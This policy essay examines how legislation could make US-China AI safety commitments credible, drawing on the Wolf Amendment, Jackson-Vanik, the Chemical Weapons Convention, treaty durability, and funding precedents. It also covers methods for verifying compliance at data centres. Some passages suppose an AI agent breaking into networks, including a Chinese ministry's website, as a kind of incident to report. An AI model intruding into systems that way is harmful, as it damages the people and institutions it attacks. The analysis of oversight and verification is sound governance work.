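At the first official US-China talks on AI safety, in Geneva in 2024, Chinese negotiators treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, according to four people who were there and spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster has since warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

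The chip bills give that suspicion some support. In July, after news that the Senate would put them in its defence bill, a Chinese embassy spokesman told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If American diplomats propose a shared limit on AI training just after Congress has banned the chips China would use for it, a Chinese official may reasonably wonder whether the proposal and the ban are parts of one policy.

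The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Korea Times that governments should not trade chip access for promises about dangers that threaten everyone, and should settle for more visibility into each other's safety work. This is sensible for incident reports, which both governments have their own reasons to want. It is less convincing for inspections, because China would be exposing its data centres to a military rival and would probably want something substantial in return.

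### The Wolf Amendment

Some bans stop officials from meeting a rival at all. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added one to a government funding act as a rider, a condition attached to an appropriation. Congress has kept it in force through later funding acts. The original version barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to collaborate or coordinate "bilaterally in any way with China". Only a later law could authorise an exception, so no official could waive it.

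The Obama administration defied the rider within weeks. In May, John Holdren, the director of the science office, took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington, which cost his office about $3,500. The Justice Department defended him in a legal opinion that September. It argued that the Constitution entrusts diplomacy to the president, who may choose whom to send, and that Congress could not use a spending condition to keep the science office out of diplomatic talks.

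In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that Holdren's office had violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. The auditors did not try to settle the constitutional argument. In their view, an agency must obey a statute that a president has signed unless a court strikes it down.

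No court ever decided the case, but Congress cut the science office's annual budget from $6.6 million to $4.5 million in its next funding act. The Supreme Court later ruled on a related question in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). It held that the president alone decides which foreign states to recognise, but refused to endorse a broader claim to exclusive control of diplomacy.

The Justice Department's argument would be of little use against a chip ban, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Even if a president has a right to send his science adviser to meet with Chinese officials, that right doesn't extend to letting Nvidia sell China chips that Congress has banned.

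The funding act that cut the science office's budget also softened the rider. NASA or the science office could work with China after certifying to Congress that the activity carried no risk of passing on technology or information with security or economic implications. Later versions lengthened the notice period from 14 days to 30, involved the FBI, and excluded dealings with Chinese officials whom the United States had found directly involved in human rights abuses. The waiver is narrow and suits exchanges that few in Congress would oppose.

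NASA has used the Wolf Amendment's certification exception for safety. In early 2021, when China's Tianwen-1 spacecraft was arriving at Mars, the two countries exchanged data on their spacecraft's orbits to reduce the risk of a collision. That is an encouraging precedent for sharing AI incident reports, but these would be harder to certify because a useful account of how an AI agent broke into a network may also show how to break into others, whereas orbital data reveals little about how to build a spacecraft.

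Officials can also read a ban too broadly. In 2013 a NASA research centre refused to admit Chinese scientists to a conference on distant planets, and several American astronomers boycotted the event. Wolf wrote to NASA that his amendment covered dealings with the Chinese government and its companies, and did not bar individual Chinese scientists from a multinational conference. NASA reversed the decision, but the United States had already lost some goodwill.

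The Wolf Amendment's ban doesn't seem to have won any concession from China. It contains no condition that Beijing could meet to end it, so Chinese officials had nothing to bargain over. China went on to build its own space station, but it might well have done so anyway, because the United States had kept it out of the International Space Station before the amendment existed.

The rider probably still covers the science office, though Congress can change the wording each year. The 2024 funding act named the office along with NASA and the National Space Council, and the 2025 act kept the same conditions. The office now does a good deal of work on AI. In spring 2026 it accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, and the June text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have the office's director help write the national strategy on chips.

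The rider does not stop the new dialogue with China, because the ban doesn't apply to the Treasury, which leads the American side. It also allows the science office to join talks among several countries. But if the Treasury wants the office's experts at a bilateral meeting with China, the office may first have to certify that their presence is harmless. That takes at least a month, which is too long in an emergency.

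### Jackson-Vanik

The Jackson-Vanik amendment is the best-known American attempt to use trade restrictions as leverage. In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants a heavy tax, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Two months later the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Congress had to approve the lower tariffs, and Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, both Democrats, proposed withholding them until Moscow let people emigrate.

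Their amendment became part of the Trade Act of 1974. It denies normal tariffs and government-backed credit to countries without market economies if they refuse their citizens the right to emigrate or charge them more than a nominal fee to leave. The president can waive the ban, normally for a year at a time, if he reports that the waiver will promote free emigration and that he has received assurances about the country's future conduct. Originally, either house of Congress could vote to end a renewed waiver.

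The threat seemed to work before it became law. The Soviet government stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973. Jackson then pressed for a large increase in emigration, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger spent much of 1974 negotiating with both him and the Soviets. In October, Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters setting out what the United States understood the Soviets to have promised. Jackson told reporters that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year.

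A week later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, gave Kissinger a letter rejecting this account. Kissinger didn't show it to Congress. Moscow published it on 18 December, but Congress still passed the Trade Act two days later. A separate law limited new American government loans to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, far less than Moscow had hoped. On 10 January 1975 the Soviet government told Washington that it would not put the trade agreement into effect.

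The table gives approximate figures for Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union. Published counts differ slightly.

| Year | Emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | |
| 1972 | 32,000 | Moscow introduces the tax and signs the trade agreement |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Moscow stops collecting the tax |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Congress passes Jackson-Vanik in December |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
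| 1979 | 51,000 | The two countries sign the SALT II arms treaty |
| 1980 | 21,000 | Relations worsen after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1986 | under 1,000 | |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev loosens emigration rules |

Kissinger blamed the amendment for the fall in emigration. He argued that private diplomacy had raised emigration from a few hundred people in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973, and that a public demand made it humiliating for Moscow to keep letting people leave. The amendment's defenders include Natan Sharansky, who spent nine years in Soviet prisons after campaigning for the right to leave. They believe it kept up the pressure until the Soviet leaders gave way.

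The emigration figures don't settle the argument. Emigration fell by two-fifths in 1974, before the amendment became law, reached its highest level of the decade in 1979, while the amendment was in force, and collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan. Supporters can argue that Moscow let people go in 1979 in the hope of earning a waiver, but Moscow also wanted the Senate to approve the arms treaty, and emigration seems to have risen and fallen with the general state of relations. The cap on loans also makes the Soviet decision of January 1975 harder to interpret, because credit was probably worth more to Moscow than lower tariffs on exports that were largely raw materials. Soviet leaders were willing to drop the tax quietly in 1973, but they refused a larger and more public bargain two years later.

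The ban also long outlasted the problem it addressed. Washington found in 1994 that Russia fully complied with the emigration rules, but Congress did not release Russia from the amendment until 2012, in an act that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. Russia had normal tariffs in the meantime, but only conditionally. Other governments could conclude that meeting an American condition may not bring the full reward for many years.

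### When a waiver gives leverage

The amendment worked better against Romania, which had had normal tariffs under a yearly waiver since 1975. In late 1982 its government introduced an education tax on emigrants much like the Soviet one. President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983 that he would end the lower tariffs on 30 June. Romania promised not to collect the tax, and Reagan renewed the waiver. Romania had a benefit to lose and could keep it by making one fairly small concession, which Reagan could reward at once. But in 1988 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu gave up the lower tariffs rather than keep answering American complaints about human rights.

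A waiver can also be too easy to use. China received one every year from 1980, and in May 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered that the next year's renewal would depend on China's progress on human rights. China made few of the changes he asked for, but American companies warned that they would lose business without the waiver. Clinton renewed it in May 1994 while admitting that China had fallen short. The Chinese had judged correctly that he would not carry out a threat that would hurt American exporters.

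The chip ban in the June text avoids that weakness, since no president could give in. But it would give little leverage over China's conduct, because nothing China did would entitle it to restricted chips. Congress could create some leverage by copying parts of Jackson-Vanik. It might let Commerce license a limited amount of rented computing for a year at a time, once officials had certified that China was admitting inspectors. Congress could cancel the arrangement by an ordinary law. The president could then offer China computing in return for inspections, but could not legally offer it without them.

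China might still refuse. Inspection is a much larger demand than dropping a tax, and a condition in an American statute could strike Beijing as the kind of trap Sullivan described. Jackson added new conditions after the Soviets stopped collecting the tax, so China would also need confidence that Congress wouldn't do the same.

Many supporters of the chip ban would reject such a waiver because they think no Chinese promise is worth the military risk. If they are right about the risk, a ban without a waiver is the better law. But they should then defend the ban as a way to keep chips out of Chinese hands, and accept that a president who wants inspections will have to offer China something else in return, such as lower tariffs or access to American data centres.

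## Laws that make a promise believable

Congress can also pass laws that help a negotiator, either by giving the government the power to do what he promises or by making the promise hard for a later president to drop. A Texas death-penalty case shows what can happen without that power. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate, and it ordered a review of their cases. President George W. Bush accepted the ruling and told the state courts to carry it out, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas, because no act of Congress made such rulings enforceable in American courts. Texas executed José Medellín that August.

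The United States failed to fulfil a binding duty even though its president wanted to. Putnam called this involuntary defection, and an AI agreement that depends on private companies would be especially prone to it.

### Reporting incidents

Triolo's point that both governments first need laws requiring companies to report incidents matters more for laboratory accidents than for attacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be either deliberate attacks using AI or accidents during AI research. If an attack shut down a hospital, the hospital would notice, and its government could tell the other side without help from an AI company. But if a model misbehaves inside a laboratory, people outside the company might not find out unless a law makes the company report it.

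California's reporting law would help a president only a little. As passed in 2025, it gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents to a state office, which may forward the reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. An incident generally counts as critical only if it kills or injures someone or points to a risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website and hurt nobody, the break-in might therefore go unreported, although Triolo thinks such break-ins are a likely reason to use the channel.

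A federal law could also specify what officials may pass on. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A company that expects details of its security flaws to reach Beijing has good reason to report as little as it can. If a statute listed what may leave the country, companies could judge the risk before reporting, and Chinese officials would know what a report was likely to contain.

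### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best American test of whether a law can open private industry to foreign inspectors. It bans chemical weapons and lets an international body, the OPCW, inspect civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Governments had until July to declare their relevant plants, but the American declaration left out commercial ones because Congress had not yet passed the law that would extend the convention's duties to private companies, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group.

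The Senate passed its version of that law within weeks. The House attached its own to a bill against companies that helped Iran build missiles, and President Clinton vetoed that bill. Congress finally enacted the law in October 1998 as part of a huge spending act, and the administration took another 14 months to issue rules for industry. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reports that the OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999 but, when it couldn't, moved some of those inspections to other countries, whose governments resented receiving more visits than the United States received.

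The act that the U.S. Congress eventually passed grants real powers. Inspectors may examine anything at a covered plant that bears on compliance, including records and equipment. The owner can refuse entry, with or without a reason, but the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue one promptly once officials show, among other things, that the convention covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it by the agreed procedures. Obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

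Congress also tried to reassure the companies. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably so that inspections don't lead to fines for environmental or safety violations. If a company presents enough initial evidence that an inspector leaked its trade secrets, the government must disprove the claim or it may have to pay compensation.

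Other clauses weaken the promise. The president may refuse an inspection of any facility if he finds that it may threaten national security. The convention gives governments no such right, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Inspectors also may not send samples to a laboratory abroad. The convention's supporters called these provisions "treaty-breaking" and feared that other governments would copy them.

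A country can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another of cheating. If the owner of the site objects, officials need a criminal search warrant, so they must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard.

No country seems to have ever demanded a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one, though the U.S. Code still allows it. The act therefore makes the American promise to accept routine inspections fairly credible, but it offers much less assurance to a government that suspects the United States of hiding something.

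By July 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 74 of its 193 members had not told the OPCW that they had laws covering all the basic measures, according to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could start checking compliance with an AI agreement using simple methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. More ambitious methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for the missing technology. Relying on access makes legislation more important, since an American company could turn inspectors away unless Congress passed a law like the chemical weapons act.

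*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. The table pairs each with the legislation it would probably need in the United States.

| Method described by Baker and colleagues | Legislation it would probably need |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips that record how companies use them | A duty on chipmakers to build them in and on operators to leave them switched on |
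| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | A duty on data-centre owners to install devices that both countries have examined |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | A duty to install them, and to hand over enough information for others to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protection from dismissal, and from lawsuits or prosecution for revealing secrets |
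| Interviews with staff | A duty on companies to make staff available, though people could still refuse to incriminate themselves |
| Spying by the other country | None |

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowing and interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, because neither depends on new technology. The legal preparation might be harder, because an engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a secret training run could be prosecuted under American trade secrets law, and possibly under espionage law, unless Congress had made an exception.

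Congress also could not simply copy the chemical weapons act. That act exempts research data and personnel data from inspection unless the convention itself requires them, and a company could well describe the code and logs of a training run as research data. An AI agreement would have to expressly list code and logs as subject to inspection.

The ban on sending samples abroad would also make verification harder. One way to check what a company has done with its chips is to repeat part of the work in a data centre that both countries trust. If the samples could not leave the United States, that data centre would have to be there too, and Chinese experts would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with it.

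A government might avoid foreign inspectors if it had a regulator that others trusted. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) proposed that Britain rely where possible on credible assurances from foreign regulators, while keeping the power to act directly in an emergency. Britain has yet to pass such a law. The idea seems workable between allies, but it is hard to imagine the United States accepting a Chinese regulator's assurances about a system with military uses.

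### What passing a law tells other governments

A government that can keep a promise may not intend to. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they are serious. They can sink costs by spending something upfront that they will not get back, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to be worse off later if they break their word, usually because people at home would punish them.

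Suppose a government wants China to admit inspectors and promises in return to halt any training run that looks dangerous. The government would gain 10 points from the deal if it is honest, and 6 more if it is dishonest and breaks its promise later. China can't tell whether it is honest.

If the government spends *S* points on monitoring equipment before the deal, an honest government ends up with 10 − *S* and a dishonest one with 16 − *S*. Deterring the dishonest government would take at least 16 points of spending, but the honest one would give up at 10, so the spending can't show which kind of government is making the promise. If a law instead imposes an 8-point penalty for breaking the promise, even the dishonest government will keep it, because cheating would leave it 2 points worse off. The honest government loses nothing under the law because it never intended to cheat.

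Sunk costs are a better signal of honesty when honest governments have more to gain from a deal than dishonest ones. An honest government that expected the deal to last for many years and valued it at 30 points could spend 20 on equipment and come out ahead. A dishonest government that expected to gain only 16 would not spend that much.

In Fearon's model of military crises, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Leaders in the model also never bluff, which he admits is hard to reconcile with history. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on tied hands, traces the idea to Schelling's work in the 1950s. He argues that governments have usually avoided tying their hands because they feared being stuck with a war they didn't want.

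A statute can help make a promise believable in two ways. Its sponsors use up time and political favours to pass it, which a government that didn't intend to keep the promise might not bother to do. Once it passes, anyone who wants to escape the promise has to repeal the law or be seen to ignore it. How much that hurts them politically depends on whether anyone at home cares. Voters might well punish a president who allowed the release of a dangerous model. They are less likely to notice if he stops sending incident reports to Beijing, and some would applaud him.

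Presidents may also have to make large concessions to win the Senate's consent to a treaty. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, compares arms control agreements signed by Republican and Democratic presidents. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush won approval easily. Jimmy Carter nearly won it with higher defence spending, but a series of crises then turned opinion against the Soviet Union. Barack Obama won approval of the New START treaty with Russia by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear forces.

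Kreps and colleagues attribute the difference to what senators can know. Most can't judge whether a treaty is safe, and they suspect that a president who dislikes military spending would sign even a bad one. They therefore wait for a hawkish colleague with expert knowledge to endorse it, and that colleague can ask for something in return. His endorsement still reassures them when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a real hawk would not accept concessions in exchange for supporting a dangerous deal.

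It is less clear how a foreign government should interpret such a concession. Obama's showed how much he wanted New START, but it also meant that the limits on American weapons came with a programme to renew them. A future president who disliked the AI arms race might likewise have to offer the Senate more money for military AI to win its support for an agreement with China. That could help the agreement pass but make it less attractive to the Chinese.

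Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argues more broadly that democracies make more reliable partners when their legislatures take a regular part in foreign policy. Legislators who have had a say object sooner, so foreign governments learn early what won't pass. These legislators are also more willing to vote for the laws and money that a deal needs. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) observes that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them.

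One of her examples is Denmark, whose parliament supervises its ministers' negotiations in the European Union unusually closely. Denmark also had one of the best records of turning European rules into national law. An efficient civil service might explain part of that record, but the example still counts against the idea that a strong parliament mainly hinders international cooperation.

If Martin is right, a president who wants an AI agreement with China to last should involve Congress early. Members who had no part in it would have little reason to defend it, and the Chinese would not learn in advance whether Congress would support it.

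### Promises after a change of government

The Iran nuclear deal is the best-known recent case of a new president abandoning an American promise. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty. He eased American sanctions largely by using waivers in the sanctions laws, which remained in force, so his successor could bring those sanctions back by not renewing the waivers.

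In March 2015, 47 Republican senators who opposed the deal warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, but he could not give one.

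With the Iran nuclear deal, Obama probably had to choose between a weak promise and none, so the deal's weakness does not show that he should have sought a treaty. He would have needed 67 senators to vote for a treaty, and in September 2015, 58 senators tried to bring a resolution against the deal to a vote.

Biden's executive order on AI was even shorter-lived. He issued it in October 2023, using an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not change the statute, but any foreign government counting on those reports would have lost them at once, because Biden could not commit his successor to requiring them.

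More formal agreements seem to last longer. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) examined all 7,966 American treaties and executive agreements reported in the State Department's register of agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. It used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an agreement will end in any given year and can include agreements still in force when the study period ended. Treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop out of the register, even after Nyarko accounted for other influences, such as which president was in office.

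A small difference in the yearly rate at which agreements end becomes large over time. In a hypothetical case where 4% of executive agreements and 2% of treaties ended each year, 44% of the executive agreements and 67% of the treaties would still be in force after 20 years.

Nyarko attributes the gap to the political difficulty of getting the Senate's consent. Presidents accept that difficulty for promises they take seriously, so foreign governments can trust those promises more. If he is right, the treaty form is partly a signal, from which China could infer that a president was unusually committed to an AI agreement. But a half-hearted president could not make his agreement last just by choosing that form.

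His critics question what the register can measure. Koremenos (2019), a political scientist who studies how governments design agreements, objects that a longer agreement isn't necessarily more serious. New START, for instance, was to last ten years unless the two sides extended it. An AI agreement might sensibly be just as short, because the technology changes fast.

Cohen (2019) notes that the data also combine very different kinds of executive agreement. Presidents make some on their own authority. Others are congressional-executive agreements, which both houses of Congress authorise by simple majority, usually in advance and in broad terms. The law professor Oona Hathaway argues in *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008) that congressional-executive agreements can bind the United States more strongly than treaties. She emphasises enforcement in American courts.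 When Congress approves an agreement by passing a law, the same law can require companies and officials to comply. A treaty often needs a separate act for this after the Senate consents, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

Nyarko's finding and Hathaway's argument are compatible. A typical executive agreement may be less durable than a typical treaty, while one that Congress has written into detailed legislation could be stronger than either. Hathaway's version is attractive for an AI agreement that depends on private companies. It would also need fewer votes than a treaty, though in practice still 60 in the Senate.

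Joining a treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate, but presidents claim the right to withdraw without one, so a treaty gives less protection against a determined president than the vote might suggest. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew it from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, both without asking the Senate first.

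An implementing law can outlast such a withdrawal and still lose much of its effect. If a president left the Chemical Weapons Convention, making chemical weapons would still be a crime under American law. But officials who want a warrant for a routine inspection must first show that the convention is in force for the United States. The president could therefore end those inspections without asking Congress to repeal anything. An AI law with similar wording would have the same weakness.

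### Repeal and refusal to enforce

The conventional view in Britain and the United States is that a legislature cannot stop its successors from repealing its laws. Parliament came close to trying in 2011, when it passed an act that usually required two-thirds of the House of Commons to agree to an early election. When Boris Johnson's government could not get two-thirds in 2019, Parliament passed a short new act, by simple majority, that set an election date.

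Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dissented in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), arguing that nothing in the US Constitution clearly prevents Congress from passing a law that later Congresses could repeal only with, say, a two-thirds vote. In their view, legislatures already bind their successors in practice when they borrow money or sign long contracts, and a power to do so openly would help governments make believable promises.

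Two other law professors, John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky, replied that a majority about to lose office could use such a power to protect its policies from the voters who had rejected it. American courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view, so a foreign government would be unwise to rely on it.

An American statute still has considerable protection, because the obstacles to passing a law also apply to repealing it. If Congress enacted an incident-reporting law in 2027 and a president who opposed it took office in 2029, the Senate's 60-vote hurdle would help keep the law in place.

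But a president might not need to repeal a law to get around it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Senate vote was 79 to 18. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, and it took effect two days later. On 20 January, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, then renewed that instruction for the rest of the year. The statute allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way.

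Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores when the law took effect. They restored it in February, after the Attorney General assured them they would not face penalties. A statute can evidently influence large companies as long as they think someone might enforce it. Once the administration had promised not to enforce this one, the votes in Congress and the Supreme Court's ruling made little practical difference.

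A president could treat an AI safety law the same way. If he told developers that he would not punish them for failing to report incidents, some would probably stop reporting them. China would have little recourse, because American courts rarely order the government to enforce a law against a private company. Congress could hold hearings or block the president's nominees, but it did little to make Trump enforce the TikTok law, even though large majorities of both parties had voted for it.

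*Treaty-Following AI* proposes reducing the dependence on officials by designing government AI agents to refuse instructions that would break a designated treaty. A new president could not then make those agents breach the agreement just by ordering them to. But he could order engineers to replace them, so the other country would still need a way to check which agents were in use. The proposal also does not cover agents that private companies deploy, and those companies would be central to any agreement on incidents or training runs.

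### Reading Chinese law

American officials have a different difficulty with Chinese promises, because they find it hard to tell how far a Chinese law constrains the people who passed it.

Sceptics think domestic law hardly constrains China's leaders. The Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so its leaders can change or ignore a law without defeating an opposition. In 2018 the National People's Congress removed the presidential term limit from China's constitution by 2,958 votes to 2. Sceptics also point to Hong Kong. China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the 1997 handover, first in a 1984 treaty with Britain and then in a law of its own in 1990. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the local legislature. Britain said this breached the treaty, which China denied.

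The opposing view starts from the effect of law inside China, where the leadership can use it to quickly tell ministries and companies what it expects. China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect and four years before the United States had its industry rules in place. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in some cases within an hour. On paper, Beijing may therefore be better placed than Washington to supply the incident channel, at least when an AI accident also counts as a cybersecurity incident.

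Public promises may also bind the leaders of one-party states. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that these leaders can lose office if they back down in public, because senior party figures can punish them, and that this makes their threats about as believable as those of democratic leaders. Her argument applies best when those figures can realistically remove the leader, which looks less likely under Xi than under his predecessor.

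China also changes governments far less often. Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, while the American presidency has changed parties three times since then. A promise from Xi has arguably had a better chance of surviving the past decade than one from an American president. But that reliability depends on Xi continuing to want the same thing, and a foreign government would have little warning if he changed his mind. An internal party instruction that overrode a published Chinese law might never come to light, whereas a repeal bill in Congress is public.

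Chinese law is therefore better evidence that Beijing could keep a promise than that it will. That evidence is still useful for the incident channel. American negotiators could ask China to publish a rule that names the office responsible for reporting AI incidents and sets a deadline for each report. The rule would not show how Beijing would behave in a crisis, but the Americans would know whom to call and could notice if the reports stopped coming.

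## Budget lines behind international promises

The incident channel and any joint testing programme would need funding every year. A foreign government relying on either has to judge who could cut it off and how quickly.

### Five ways to promise money

The table lists five kinds of promise, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Kind of promise | Who can stop the money | How fast |
|---|---|---|
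| Political pledge | The government that made it | The same day |
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, by not renewing it; in the United States, sometimes the president, by withholding it | At the end of the year, or within weeks |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry or a new government, by reopening it | Usually at the next budget |
| Spending target in statute | The legislature, by repealing it; the government, if the law lets it miss the target | From one budget to several years |
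| Legally enforceable long-term pledge | Nobody, unless the recipient agrees or the government defaults | Not until the last payment, if the government honours the contract |

Governments do keep some political pledges. In 2014 NATO's members said they would aim to spend 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. Only three spent that much that year, and most of the others reached the target after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when they had their own reasons to spend more.

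Most American programmes abroad rely on annual appropriations. If each yearly vote had a 95% chance of providing the full sum, and the votes were independent, a ten-year promise would have about a 60% chance of being fully funded. The real odds are probably better, because legislators tend to renew what they funded the year before.

A late budget can also interrupt the work. When Congress missed its deadline in autumn 2025, much of the federal government shut down for 43 days, and agencies without funding could continue only a few activities, such as protecting life and property. A channel for AI incidents might be allowed to continue, but a joint testing programme probably wouldn't.

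A multi-year settlement removes most of this yearly uncertainty for an agency. Britain's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until spring 2029, although Parliament still approves the money each year and the Treasury can revise the figures. The European Union's seven-year budget framework is harder to change, because all member governments have to agree.

### Fuel oil for North Korea

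In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its known nuclear programme in return for two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and for heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was built. The Congressional Research Service (2001) gives the oil schedule as 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996. A consultant estimated that the yearly amount equalled 45% of North Korea's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996.

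President Clinton's administration promised the oil before it had the money. It paid through KEDO, a consortium it founded with Japan and South Korea, and Congress voted on the American contribution every year. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1999 report by Congress's auditors, found that deliveries were irregular in the first three years because KEDO could not always pay for them.

At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998, a senator said that KEDO had delivered only 152,000 tons so far in its current year and owed $47 million from earlier years. North Korea's foreign ministry had warned in May that the consequences would be "unpredictably serious" if the Americans kept repeating "empty words".

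The oil delivered up to July 1999 cost $222 million for 1.9 million tons, or about $117 a ton. At that price, a year's supply of 500,000 tons would cost $58 million. Congress had provided $38 million for 1998, plus $10 million that it would release only if other countries gave a similar amount. If they did, KEDO would have just enough to buy the year's oil, with no money left to pay its debts.

Congress threatened to give KEDO nothing for 1999, then granted the full $35 million Clinton had requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*. Congress also attached new conditions, including the appointment of a policy coordinator for North Korea.

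North Korea did eventually receive the oil. By the end of July 1999 it had received 1.9 million tons, compared with the little over 1.8 million due under the schedule above. The annual votes had made deliveries unreliable without reducing the total much, but late oil is a serious problem for a country that needs it for heating in winter.

Critics of Congress argue that the delays gave North Korea a reason to doubt American promises and to keep other options open. Their opponents argue that North Korea was cheating and that oil delivered on time would not have stopped it. They point to the secret uranium enrichment programme that American officials disclosed in October 2002.

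The timing gives each side some support. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) judged that the agreement had frozen the known programme, so the freeze had survived the worst years for oil deliveries. It ended only after KEDO deliberately suspended the oil in November 2002. Within about a month, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. Late oil evidently didn't break the freeze, but it may have encouraged the secret programme, which seems to have begun in the same years. The reactors were also far behind schedule. The target date was 2003, but KEDO didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002.

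An AI agreement could face the same problem if a president promised China a steady supply of something Congress had to fund each year, such as computing time for joint safety tests.

### Britain's aid target

Britain's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires the government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid every year, a target rich countries first endorsed at the United Nations in 1970. Britain met the target each year from 2013 to 2020.

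In November 2020, after heavy borrowing during the pandemic, the government announced that it would cut aid to 0.5% the following year. Ministers first said they would change the law, then decided they didn't need to. Section 2 of the act requires a government that misses the target to give Parliament a statement explaining why. The explanation may cite economic or fiscal circumstances, or events abroad. Under Section 3, this statement is the only way to hold the government to account. Missing the target does not make any decision unlawful, so an aid charity could not ask a court to order the spending.

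In July 2021 the House of Commons voted 333 to 298 to approve the government's conditions for returning aid spending to 0.7% of GNI. The government would have to be borrowing only for investment, and its underlying debt would have to be falling. In February 2025 a Labour government announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence. In July 2025 Baroness Chapman, the development minister, said the latest forecast showed that the conditions would not be met before the next election, according to UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025).

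The duty to spend 0.7% is still law, even though the government plans to spend less than half of that. The act made the cuts more embarrassing and let critics point to a broken legal duty, but it didn't protect the money. A foreign government that read only the headline target would have greatly overestimated what Britain had promised. A law that required a country to fund AI safety at a fixed level could fail in the same way if the only penalty for underspending were having to send a letter to the legislature.

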